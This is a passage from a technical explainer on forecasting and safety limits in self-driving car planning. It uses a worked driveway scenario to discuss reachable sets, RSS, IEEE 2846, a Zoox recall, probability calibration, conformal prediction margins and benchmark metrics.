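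By default, Koschi and Althoff assume cars can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², with a lower limit on acceleration above 7 m/s because engine power is limited. The table shows how far forward the creeping car's front could be under these limits, with and without the rule that it must give way. It also includes the forecast "pulls out" for comparison.

| Time | Forecast "pulls out" | Furthest physically possible | Furthest if it must give way |
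|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 s | 2.0 m | 5.0 m | 2.7 m |
| 1.5 s | 3.75 m | 10.1 m | 2.7 m |
| 2 s | 6.0 m | 16.4 m | 2.7 m |

If only physical limits constrain the other car, it could be in the lane after 0.7 s, long before the ego car gets there. The ego car may still hold its speed briefly, as long as it could stop before the driveway. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 14.1 m to stop, so it has to start braking within 1.06 s.

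But a parked car produces almost the same set. A stationary car with its front 2.7 m from the lane could be in the lane after 0.8 s. There is no speed at which the ego car could always either stop short of the driveway or clear it within 0.8 s. It would therefore wait for as long as anyone sat in the parked car, which is a clear case of the freezing robot problem. A weaker standard, passive safety, requires only that the ego car be stationary when another car hits it. Under that standard, it could pass the driveway at about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h).

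Assuming that the other car will give way, as the rule requires, removes the difficulty, because the set then ends at the edge of the lane and the ego car can drive on. But if the driver pulls out as forecast, the car crosses that edge after 1.2 s, when the ego car is 11.7 m away, and the ego car would hit it at about 6 m/s even when braking at 8 m/s². CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a page on the group's software, explains that the program drops an assumption about a road user as soon as that road user breaks it. This enlarges the set for the next plan, but too late to prevent the collision at the driveway.

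Koschi and Althoff tested the method in 2019 on four drives in a BMW, each along 17 km of urban and rural roads near Munich. The computer predicted the sets during the drives, in about 10 ms per planning step, and the researchers computed paths afterwards. They found a safe path in all but a few of 29,818 steps. In one of the failures, the software had no information about priority, so the set for an oncoming car spread across the ego car's lane.

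Koschi and Althoff also used the drives to measure how often real road users broke the assumptions. The assumptions held well for cars, but those for pedestrians and cyclists often had to be corrected. Cars exceeded the acceleration limit of 8 m/s² in only 0.03% of about 91,000 observations. The highest value was over 14 m/s², which is more than road tyres can manage, so it was probably a sensor error. Pedestrians exceeded their acceleration limit of 1 m/s² in 7% of observations and their top speed of 2 m/s in 6%. Cyclists were outside their assigned lanes in 31%. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to measurement error and incomplete maps.

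### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped that regulators would settle the values early, but so far standards bodies have mainly settled which quantities a company must choose values for. The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. An overview from that January defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must set a limit for. When the ego car follows another vehicle, the quantity is that vehicle's braking. At an intersection with a blocked view, the quantities include the acceleration of road users who may be hidden. The overview gives the limits as symbols, without figures.

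The overview identified only two comparable assumptions in regulation at the time. A German rule allows an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 28.5 m in the example. A UN rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking above 5 m/s² by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre. RSS may require braking at 6.8 m/s² at the driveway, well above that threshold.

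Choosing the figures is hard because people vary. IEEE's companion review of research found average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings. It also found one jaywalker moving at 4.6 m/s and another running at 12.4 m/s, about as fast as a champion sprinter. Both exceed Koschi and Althoff's limit of 2 m/s.

According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment to the standard, 2846a, adds more situations and kinds of road user, and a separate guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 to help companies apply the assumptions. Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, which depend on learned forecasts, are among the group's eight voting members and are helping to write the limits.

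Connected Automated Driving (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). The regulation differs from RSS in its approach, however. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the negotiators' reports, quotes a co-chair as explaining that the drafts relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will therefore probably keep choosing and defending most figures like the 8 m/s² themselves.

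### The forecast inside the limit

The main objection to this view is that a limit on reasonable behaviour is itself a forecast. If the ego car assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², it gives harder braking a probability of zero. If it assumes that the creeping driver will give way, it predicts one of the three futures in the forecaster's list and leaves out the others. IEEE's definition partly supports this objection, because nobody can say what has a credible rate of occurrence without studying how often people do it. RSS even includes an ordinary forecast, since the ego car plans an evasive manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will keep its present acceleration and, if it stops, will stay at rest.

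A limit still differs from a learned forecast in two ways. Setting one doesn't require estimating which of the allowed futures is likely, which is the hardest part of forecasting. A limit also consists of a few published numbers, so a regulator, a rival or a court can dispute them, and anyone with recordings can count how often drivers exceed them. A neural forecaster's errors are spread over millions of parameters, which makes them harder to examine. A limit may still be wrong, however.

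Attempts to make the limits less cautious bring them closer to forecasts. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses a vehicle's recent motion to estimate which accelerations and steering movements its driver is using, and computes the reachable set from those alone. The resulting sets are smaller, which gives the ego car more room. But the driver in the driveway has only rolled forward slowly, and a set based on that motion would probably leave out the sudden start that the ego car most needs to allow for.

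Perception is the other weak point, because the distance formula depends on accurate measurements of the gap and speeds. Koschi and Althoff's method can account for a known margin of error by starting from a range of positions and speeds, but not for a car that the sensors missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception errors separately, by requiring at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. IEEE leaves both perception and prediction errors out of its standard and says that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

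The method adds imaginary road users to account for things that no sensor could see. Koschi and Althoff place them at the edge of the visible area, moving at any speed the rules allow. In a simulated junction where the ego car could see 33 m, they added 3 vehicles, 2 cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. If a hedge hid the driveway, the ego car would have to allow for a hidden car every time it passed. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reduces this caution by keeping track of what the ego car has already seen. If the ego car saw an empty stretch of road a second ago, nothing can have come far into that stretch since.

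### A forecaster that drives inside the limits

The two approaches can be combined, with the forecast guiding how the car drives and the limits ruling out what is too dangerous. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, built a layer that checks the paths from any planner against reachable sets and supplies a fallback when a path fails. In tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored other road users. Koschi and Althoff had shown the same on a small scale in a parking lot, where a self-driving BMW travelling at 2 m/s stopped for a pedestrian even though its planner had no information about them.

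*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a planner that can produce two paths each time, one it intends to follow and one that stays safe in the worst case. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes the manoeuvres. The system uses the most likely trajectories of other agents to account for interaction, and reachable sets to mark where the ego car may not go.

At the driveway, such a system would let the planner act on the forecaster's probabilities only for the 1.06 s before the ego car must brake. If a wrong forecast leads the car to hold its speed for a second, it then has to brake hard, at about 7.5 m/s², but it doesn't hit anyone.

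This protection depends on which movements of the other car the set includes. If the set includes everything the other car could physically do, the ego car is safe from a bad forecast but can't get past a driveway with a car waiting in it. If the set includes only movements in which the other driver gives way, the ego car can keep moving, but the check will allow it to hold its speed until the other driver pulls out. In that case, only the forecast can make the ego car slow down in time.

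## Can the stated probabilities be trusted?

A planner that uses the forecast to decide when to slow the ego car needs accurate probabilities, including very small ones. So far, the penalty for a wrong guess in the driveway scene has been that of a hard stop, because the ego car still had room to brake. Once that room runs out, a wrong guess means a crash. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 500 times the penalty for braking. If *p* is the chance that the other car pulls out, carrying on has an expected penalty of 500*p* and braking has a penalty of 1. The ego car should therefore brake when *p* exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%.

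If the forecaster gives a 2% chance that the other road user won't wait, carrying on has an expected loss of 10, and the car should brake. If it gives 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.5, and the car should carry on. Both forecasts mean the other road user will almost certainly wait, but they lead to opposite actions.

Exaggerating every risk would make the car brake unnecessarily, which can also cause crashes. David Shepardson of Reuters reports that US regulators investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after its vehicles braked unexpectedly and two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions. If hard braking has a 0.2% chance of causing an equally bad crash, the cost of braking doubles to 2 and the threshold for braking rises to 0.4%.

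The threshold applies to the last moment at which braking can still help. Before that, a planner can accept more risk and reassess. In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) describe a planner for simulated traffic that reconsiders its path every 0.2 s and uses a risk budget of 30%. The closest trajectory their forecaster predicts is off by an average of 0.5 m over the first 2 s and by 2.0 m at 4 s. Near an intersection, the later parts of the forecasts cover much of the road, so a planner that had to avoid all of them would reject most paths that keep the car moving.

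### A confident forecast that failed

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas in a situation much like the driveway scene. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph (18 m/s), the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan its path around that prediction. According to Shepardson, the robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right, but the other driver stopped and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, and nobody was hurt.

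The software overestimated the chance that the other car would keep moving. If the robotaxi had responded only by braking, this error would just have made it too cautious, but it also steered right, which probably made sense only if the other car moved out of the way. Suppose braking hard in the lane leaves a 5% chance of a collision whatever the other driver does, and steering behind the other car causes a collision only if that car stops. Steering is then better if the other car is more than 95% likely to keep moving. If the forecaster gives 98% when only 80% of such drivers keep moving, the planner steers, and the risk of a collision is 20% instead of 5%.

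One crash doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, since an event accurately forecast at 98% fails to happen about once in 50 times. Zoox did not state the probability in its recall report. Better evidence of an error is that Zoox used simulation to establish when the problem occurred, and treated it as a defect in all 270 vehicles that had run the software. It released an update on 16 and 17 April.

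The accounts also differ on how fast the other car was moving. Quartz quotes Zoox as saying the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but the recall report and *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the acknowledgement from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, both describe a slow approach. A fast approach would have justified more confidence that the car would keep going.

### How to check a probability

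A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, researchers sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities. If group *b* contains n_b of the N forecasts, with an average stated probability of p_b, and the event happened in a fraction f_b of them, the expected calibration error is

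ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p_b − f_b|

Li, Que and colleagues measured this in two simulated towns kept out of training. The error was about 0.01 for the weights of each agent's six possible futures. They then took 15 imaginary constant-speed paths for the ego car in each of 5,962 frames, calculated each path's collision risk from the forecasts, and counted how many paths hit another agent. The error for these collision risks was larger, about 0.07. The table shows some of the results when the forecaster used both the ego car's sensors and roadside sensors.

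| Forecast risk of a collision | Paths that hit an agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

The forecasts overestimated moderate risks, which makes a car too cautious, but underestimated the smallest risks, which matter most for the decision to brake. Of the paths with a forecast risk of zero, 2.9% led to a collision, more than 14 times the threshold of 0.2%. With the ego car's sensors alone, the figure was 7.1%, because those sensors missed road users that the roadside sensors detected. Part of the remaining error may come from the calculation, which uses six exact trajectories for each agent, so a path that narrowly misses all six counts as free of risk. The collision rates are not crash rates, because the imaginary paths included no braking. Still, they show that a small average calibration error can hide a serious one for the smallest risks.

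*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which collisions were much rarer than the planner's stated limit on risk. It also describes the opposite problem, probability dilution, in which a vaguer forecast makes a path look safer. For example, if a forecast is centered on a strip of road 2 m wide and has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the other car has a 95% probability of being in the strip. If the standard deviation is 10 m, the probability falls to 8%, although the forecast has only become less certain.

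Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. If drivers pull out in 0.2% of similar cases, 1,000 cases will contain two pull-outs on average, with a 14% chance of none. Measuring the rate to within about a tenth of its value takes around 100 pull-outs, or 50,000 cases.

There is some evidence that better calibration improves driving. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested pedestrian forecasts with a planner and found that the planner succeeded more often when the forecasts were well calibrated. Modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference, and the better-calibrated forecasts sometimes led to longer detours. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a scene in which the same planner received forecasts from two systems. One system did not predict that a nearby car might turn right, so the planner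 did not account for the risk and chose a jerky path. The better-calibrated system raised the probability of the turn as the car neared the intersection, and the planner kept clear.

### Why winner-takes-all weights mislead

Wu and colleagues showed that winner-takes-all training behaves like k-means clustering and splits one behaviour among many trajectories. Because k-means minimises the squared distances to its centres, it also gives more centres to behaviour that varies more.

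Suppose 40% of creeping drivers wait and 60% pull out, ending up anywhere between 6 m and 18 m further forward. With four trajectories, k-means assigns one to "waits" and three to "pulls out", at 8 m, 12 m and 16 m. Training moves each weight towards the share of cases in which its trajectory is the closest, which is 40% for "waits" and 20% for each of the others. The weights for pulling out correctly add up to 60%, but "waits" has the highest single weight. If a later step keeps only "waits" and one version of "pulls out", and rescales their weights to add up to 1, the planner receives a 33% chance of pulling out instead of 60%.

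Choosing a single winner also makes the weights unstable. A driver who ends up 9.9 m ahead counts towards the 8 m trajectory, and one who ends up 10.1 m ahead counts towards the 12 m trajectory, although both did almost the same thing. With 64 trajectories close together, these small differences decide many of the labels. Wu and colleagues found that similar trajectories can receive very different probabilities.

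Two proposed repairs avoid retraining the whole forecaster. One is merging, which beat suppression on both the Waymo and nuScenes data. On nuScenes, merging had a minFDE of 2.8 m for the MTR variant, compared with 4.4 m for suppression, and 3.1 m for Wayformer, compared with 7.0 m.

The other repair keeps the trajectories and recalculates the weights, using one step of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures. For each training example with true path *y*, trajectory *k* receives a share

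wₖ = πₖ N(y; μₖ, Sₖ) / Σ_z π_z N(y; μ_z, S_z)

where πₖ is its current weight and N(y; μₖ, Sₖ) is the probability density that it gives to the true path. Suppose the driver ends up 10.5 m forward and each "pulls out" trajectory has a spread of 2 m. Winner-takes-all training gives all the credit to the 12 m trajectory. The formula gives it 61%, the 8 m trajectory 37% and the 16 m trajectory 2%. Wu and colleagues add a small network to the part of the forecaster that produces the weights, and train it to match these shares.

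The table shows the effect when suppression then chooses the final five trajectories.

| Data and forecaster | minFDE before | minFDE after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, MTR variant | 4.4 m | 3.8 m | 52% | 50% |
| nuScenes, Wayformer | 7.0 m | 5.1 m | 64% | 61% |
| Waymo, MTR variant | 5.9 m | 5.5 m | 59% | 60% |
| Waymo, Wayformer | 10.8 m | 10.3 m | 68% | 75% |

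The distances fell in every case, but much less on the Waymo data, where the miss rate rose. Another of the paper's scores adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where *p* is the probability of the closest trajectory, so subtracting minFDE leaves a penalty for the probability alone. On the Waymo data with suppression, this penalty was 0.64 for the MTR variant and 0.65 for Wayformer. Giving each of the five trajectories a 20% chance without looking at the scene would also score 0.64. Merging lowered the penalty to 0.56 for both forecasters. Recalculating the weights raised it to 0.66 and 0.71, perhaps because this shares the probability among neighbouring trajectories and leaves less for each.

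Merging made the probabilities somewhat more informative, while the recalculation mainly helped choose better trajectories. Wu and colleagues did not measure calibration directly, so their results can't show whether either change would put a 0.2% risk on the correct side of the threshold.

### What the benchmarks reward

Benchmark scores do little to correct unreliable probabilities, and different scores reward conflicting behaviour. Knoche and colleagues separate distance scores, such as minFDE (the distance from the true endpoint to the nearest forecast endpoint), from window scores, such as the miss rate and soft mAP, which check whether a forecast ends inside a window around the true endpoint. Suppose 90% of drivers end up evenly spread between 10 m and 16 m ahead, and 10% stop after 6 m. A forecaster may make two guesses, and the window extends 3 m to each side. The average minFDE is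 lowest when both guesses fall between 10 m and 16 m, whereas the miss rate is lowest with one guess at 13 m and the other at 6 m.

| Guesses | Average distance to the closer guess | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m and 14.5 m | 1.23 m | 10% |
| 6 m and 13 m | 1.35 m | 0% |

A model gets a better distance score by putting both guesses on the most common behaviour and ignoring the possibility that the driver stops, but it gets a better window score by spreading the guesses out, because a second guess in a window that is already covered doesn't improve the score.

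Unlike the distance scores, mAP takes confidence into account. When Ettinger and colleagues allowed a simple recurrent network more guesses, minADE kept improving, while mAP at 3 s and 5 s peaked at three guesses. mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure how well they are calibrated, although Ettinger and colleagues describe it that way. If a forecaster divided all its confidences by 20, turning every 2% into 0.1%, its mAP would stay the same, but the ego car would stop braking.

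Likelihood is sensitive to the actual values. *DD-MDN* (2026) notes that training on the negative log-likelihood minimizes a strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimize only by giving the true probabilities. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster gives it *p*, the expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. For rare events, however, the reward for accuracy is small. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster gives 2%, its expected loss is 0.024 instead of 0.008. Training on whole trajectories also has to get millions of positions right, so it may do little to correct such an error.

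Knoche and colleagues tested indirectly whether likelihood training produces better probabilities. They used their selection procedure for minFDE, which fits six endpoints to 3,000 samples from the forecaster's own distribution. These endpoints should do well on real traffic if the distribution matches it, but optimizing for a distribution that doesn't match can make the result worse. The table shows the minFDE of three versions of the forecaster DONUT on the Waymo validation data.

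| Training | Original endpoints | Endpoints chosen for minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.0520 m | 1.0824 m |
| Likelihood, one set of weights per trajectory | 1.0874 m | 1.0374 m |
| Likelihood, separate weights at each time step | 1.2236 m | 1.0200 m |

The winner-takes-all version was the best of the three before the selection and the worst after it. Its trajectories were good guesses, but its distribution described what drivers do less well. The selection also exposed a flaw in the forecaster QCNet, and in one version it raised minFDE from 1.34 m to 2.96 m. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to the shape of QCNet's distributions, which line up with the direction an agent was last facing. When the agent turns, the distributions no longer match its path, so QCNet widens them to compensate. QCNet's window scores still improved when endpoints were chosen to suit those scores,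 so a forecaster can look well calibrated on one kind of score and badly calibrated on another.

A model's leaderboard position also depends heavily on how its predicted endpoints are selected. On the Waymo test set, DONUT's final model, DONUT-NLL, reached a soft mAP of 0.5018 and a minFDE of 1.3280 m when endpoints were chosen for soft mAP. With a different selection rule, its minFDE improved to 1.0304 m, but its soft mAP was lower.

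The comparison of the three DONUT versions is good evidence that likelihood training describes the bulk of the distribution better, but weak evidence about small risks. An event with a 0.1% chance appears in only about three of the 3,000 samples, so it has almost no effect on where the endpoints go.

### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction avoids relying on a forecaster's own probabilities. It measures how wrong the forecasts have been and turns those errors into a safety margin. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard rule. If there are K past errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and the margin may fail with probability ε, it should equal error number

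⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose engineers have recorded 19 forecasts of creeping cars, and ε is 10%. The margin is then error number 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 1.4 m, the planner keeps the ego car at least 1.4 m away from the forecast position of the next creeping car. The reason this works is that the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, as long as it comes from the same kind of traffic. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18.

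The rule works with any forecaster, because a poor one gets a larger margin. Guaranteeing a small risk again takes much more data. For ε = 0.2%, the rule needs at least 499 past errors, and with exactly 499 the margin is the largest of them.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of past errors that the engineers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger guarantee, which holds with high confidence for the set the engineers actually have. With one simple method, a 90% margin with 95% confidence takes at least 170 past errors, and a 99.8% margin takes about 375,000. More precise methods need fewer, but at least about 1,500, because a smaller set has more than a 5% chance of containing none of the worst 0.2% of errors.

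Neither guarantee covers each type of situation separately. If creeping cars make up 5% of the recorded cases, a 90% margin could fail for all of them and still hold overall. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for creeping cars if they have enough recordings of them.

The guarantee also weakens when the traffic changes. Long and colleagues show that if the errors grow by no more than a known amount, adding that amount to the margin restores the guarantee, but engineers have to estimate the amount. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set a 90% margin on nuScenes traffic moving slower than 5 m/s. The margin held for 89.7% of other slow traffic and 99.8% of faster traffic. The guarantee didn't ensure the result for faster traffic, which differs from the traffic used to set the margin, though the paper presents the result as a sign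 of robustness. A margin that holds 99.8% of the time when engineers asked for 90% is also wider than necessary, which leaves the ego car less room.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) presents a method that adjusts the margin as conditions change. The method reaches the target rate over long periods without assumptions about the data. But a long-run rate is a poor guide to how reliable the margin is at any particular moment. Over 1,000 forecasts, a 90% margin may fail 100 times, and all 100 failures could happen at driveways.

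The hardest case is traffic that reacts to the ego car. Many planners assume that it doesn't. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) states this assumption and says that it preserves the guarantee. Suppose engineers calculate the margin from prediction errors recorded while a car held its speed past driveways. A planner that uses this margin slows down more often. Some waiting drivers then pull out in response, and the recorded errors no longer describe the traffic.

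Binny and Dixit showed in simulation that the resulting error can make margins too wide or too narrow. When only one of two agents used a margin, the other agent's position fell outside it in 0.3% of cases, against a target of 15%. There were no collisions, but the margin was so wide that the agents sometimes blocked each other, and only 90.5% of runs succeeded. When three agents all used margins, positions fell outside them in 40.4% of cases, against a target of 10%.

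Their remedy is to deploy the planner, collect new errors, recalculate the margin and repeat until it stops changing. When they also retrained the forecaster in each round, the margin settled after four rounds, the failure rates were 4.1% and 7.1%, and 97% of runs succeeded in each setting. They prove that the process converges if small changes in the margin cause only small changes in behaviour. Without retraining, the three-agent margins began to change again after more rounds, so the margin may not settle in real traffic either. An operator would also have to drive with an uncertain margin while collecting the new errors.

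### What would settle the question

The most useful test would compare stated risks with what happens when the system itself is driving. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* found no systematic comparison of this kind in the literature as of May 2026. At every planning step, an operator could record the forecast probability of a specific event, such as the creeping car entering the lane within 2 s, and later record whether it happened. The operator could then compare the forecast probabilities with how often the events happened, separately for driveways, junctions and crossings, using narrow probability ranges below 1%.

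The main difficulty is that the ego car's response changes the outcome. If it brakes and the other driver waits, nobody can tell whether that driver would have pulled out in front of a car that held its speed. The test therefore has to use forecasts that depend on the ego car's plan, and score only the forecast for the plan the car followed. Rare combinations, such as holding speed when the forecast risk is high, would have to come from simulation, which again raises the question of whether simulated drivers behave realistically.

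The large operators probably have enough data to check the probabilities for common situations. If a car creeps out of a driveway once every 100 miles, Waymo's 200 million miles contain two million examples. If 0.2% of those cars then pull out, that gives 4,000 pull-outs. If stated risks below 1% proved accurate for each type of situation, planners could use them to decide when to brake. If only risks above about 10% proved accurate, planners could still use them to decide when to ease off, but would need a separate safety limit to prevent a crash.

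## Does better forecasting of recorded traffic mean better driving?

Recorded traffic can't react to the ego car, so a recording can't show how acting on a forecast would change the traffic. Suppose a forecaster gives "pulls out" a high probability in the driveway scene. If the creeping car waited in the recording, the forecast scores badly. In a self-driving car, the same forecast would make the planner slow the car, and the creeping driver might then pull out, as forecast.

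Distance scores also don't measure how an error affects the plan. The creeping car's front is 2.7 m from the ego car's lane. Suppose it moves 3 m before the ego car arrives. A forecast of 2.5 m is only 0.5 m off, but it puts the creeping car outside the lane, so a planner with no safety margin would hold its speed and hit that car. A forecast of 8 m is 5 m off, but the planner would correctly brake.

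### Do forecasters use the other road users at all?

Forecasters could make up for some of this if they learned from recordings how road users affect one another. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much several published forecasters relied on each of their inputs. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the inputs (the agent's own past and each of its neighbours), and the winnings are the forecaster's performance. If there are n inputs and v(S) is the performance with only the inputs in the set S, the contribution of input *i* is

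φᵢ = Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n · C(n − 1, |S|)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out *i*, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with |S| members. Suppose a forecaster is off by 6 m with no inputs, 5 m with only a neighbour, 2 m with only the agent's past and 1.5 m with both. The neighbour reduces the error by 1 m when it is the first input and by 0.5 m when it is the second, so its contribution is 0.75 m. The contribution of the past is 3.75 m.

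Makansi and colleagues measured the contribution of the most influential neighbour in each scene, then averaged it over the dataset. On two collections of mostly pedestrian tracks and on nuScenes, this contribution was close to zero, about the same as that of a random agent inserted from another time or place. Removing all the neighbours on nuScenes left the average error of the forecaster Trajectron++ at 0.49 m. On tracking data from professional basketball, removing them raised its average error by 36% and its final error by 69%.

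Makansi and colleagues concluded that the forecasters could not exploit neighbours on the common benchmarks. The basketball result suggests a milder reading, that the networks can learn interaction but the benchmark recordings contain too little of it. The Waymo data fit this reading, since Ettinger and colleagues searched them for interaction and neighbour features did reduce the error there.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested for the opposite fault, where a forecaster reacts to road users who don't matter. Five people watched each 20-second Waymo validation recording and marked every agent that influenced the recording car's driver. An agent counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% of agents were relevant. The researchers then deleted the rest and had each network forecast the recording car's path again. Since the deleted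 agents had not influenced the driver, the forecast should have stayed the same.

| Forecaster | minADE, full scene | minADE, irrelevant agents deleted | Average change per scene, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) |

The average error barely changed because increases in some scenes partly offset decreases in others. For MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. The error changed by less than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by more than 1 m in some and by up to 8 m in a few. The networks did give relevant agents more weight. Deleting them changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant agents changed it by 0.051 m.

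One cause may be that the networks use parked cars instead of the map to infer where the road is. Roelofs and colleagues found forecasts that broke traffic rules after the irrelevant agents were deleted. Forecasting all agents jointly didn't solve the problem. Among versions of SceneTransformer trained on all agents, the joint forecaster was more sensitive to the deletions than the marginal one (34.5% against 26.6%). Randomly removing stationary agents from the training scenes lowered both the error and the sensitivity of one version of MultiPath++.

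### Eight forecasters in a simulator

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested forecasters by using them to drive a simulated car. They chose ten, from simple extrapolation to large neural networks, but ran only eight in the SUMMIT simulator because the other two were too slow. In each scenario, the car followed a 50 m route on a real street map among cars, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to it. Each experiment tested every forecaster in 50 scenarios.

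The researchers used two planners, which controlled only the ego car's speed. The simpler one, RVO, treats each forecast as certain and picks a speed that avoids a collision. The other, DESPOT, searches through possible futures, allowing for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions. The driving score averages safety (how rarely anything came within 1 m of the ego car), speed and smoothness, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

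Tran and colleagues also scored the forecasters open-loop on recordings from the same simulator, so the recorded and live traffic followed the same rules. Open-loop error did not predict the driving score with either planner, and DESPOT tended to drive better with forecasters that had larger errors. Scoring only the closest of several guesses improved the match between error and driving score, but larger errors still tended to accompany better driving with DESPOT.

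Tran and colleagues then measured each forecaster's error on the traffic it met while driving, and this error tracked the driving score much better. The ideal correlation is −1, meaning that driving always improves as the error falls. With RVO, the correlation for recordings was 1.00 away from the ideal, and measuring the error during driving closed 0.77 of that difference. With DESPOT, it closed 1.16 of 1.65. They therefore attribute 77.0% and 70.3% of the mismatch to the "dynamics gap", the fact that recorded traffic doesn't change with the forecaster. These figures imply correlations during driving of about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT, so forecast error accounted for half or less of the variation in DESPOT's score.

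The percentages aren't shares of a whole, because with RVO, scoring the closest of several guesses closed 0.70 of the mismatch by itself, and 0.70 and 0.77 sum to more than 1.00. The correlations also come from only eight forecasters, but the direction is the same for two very different planners.

Computing time also mattered. Each simulation step lasts 0.03 s. At 30 Hz the planner must run in real time, while at lower rates the simulator waits, giving the planner ten times as long at 3 Hz and thirty times as long at 1 Hz. The table shows the driving scores with DESPOT.

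| Forecaster | Time per forecast | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM (also uses neighbours) | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT (transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (graph network) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
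| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Nearest neighbour, with surrounding agents | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, and a single one from HiVT uses most of a 33 ms step. With thirty times as much time per step, HiVT did nearly as well as constant speed, so most of its deficit came from computing time. But it never did better than constant acceleration. Simulated road users on 50 m routes may be easier to extrapolate than real ones, in which case the table understates the value of a learned forecaster.

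### The planner that matched people worst

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, studied a related forecast, that of the ego car's own path, which many learned planners use as their plan. They worked with nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over 8 s. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road while the planner drives for 15 s. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an old formula for keeping a distance:

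acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and s* its target gap. The constants *a* and δ determine how quickly it accelerates. IDM can also control the ego car. All scores in the table range from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replayed | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
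| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned, sees no other agents) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (formula) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
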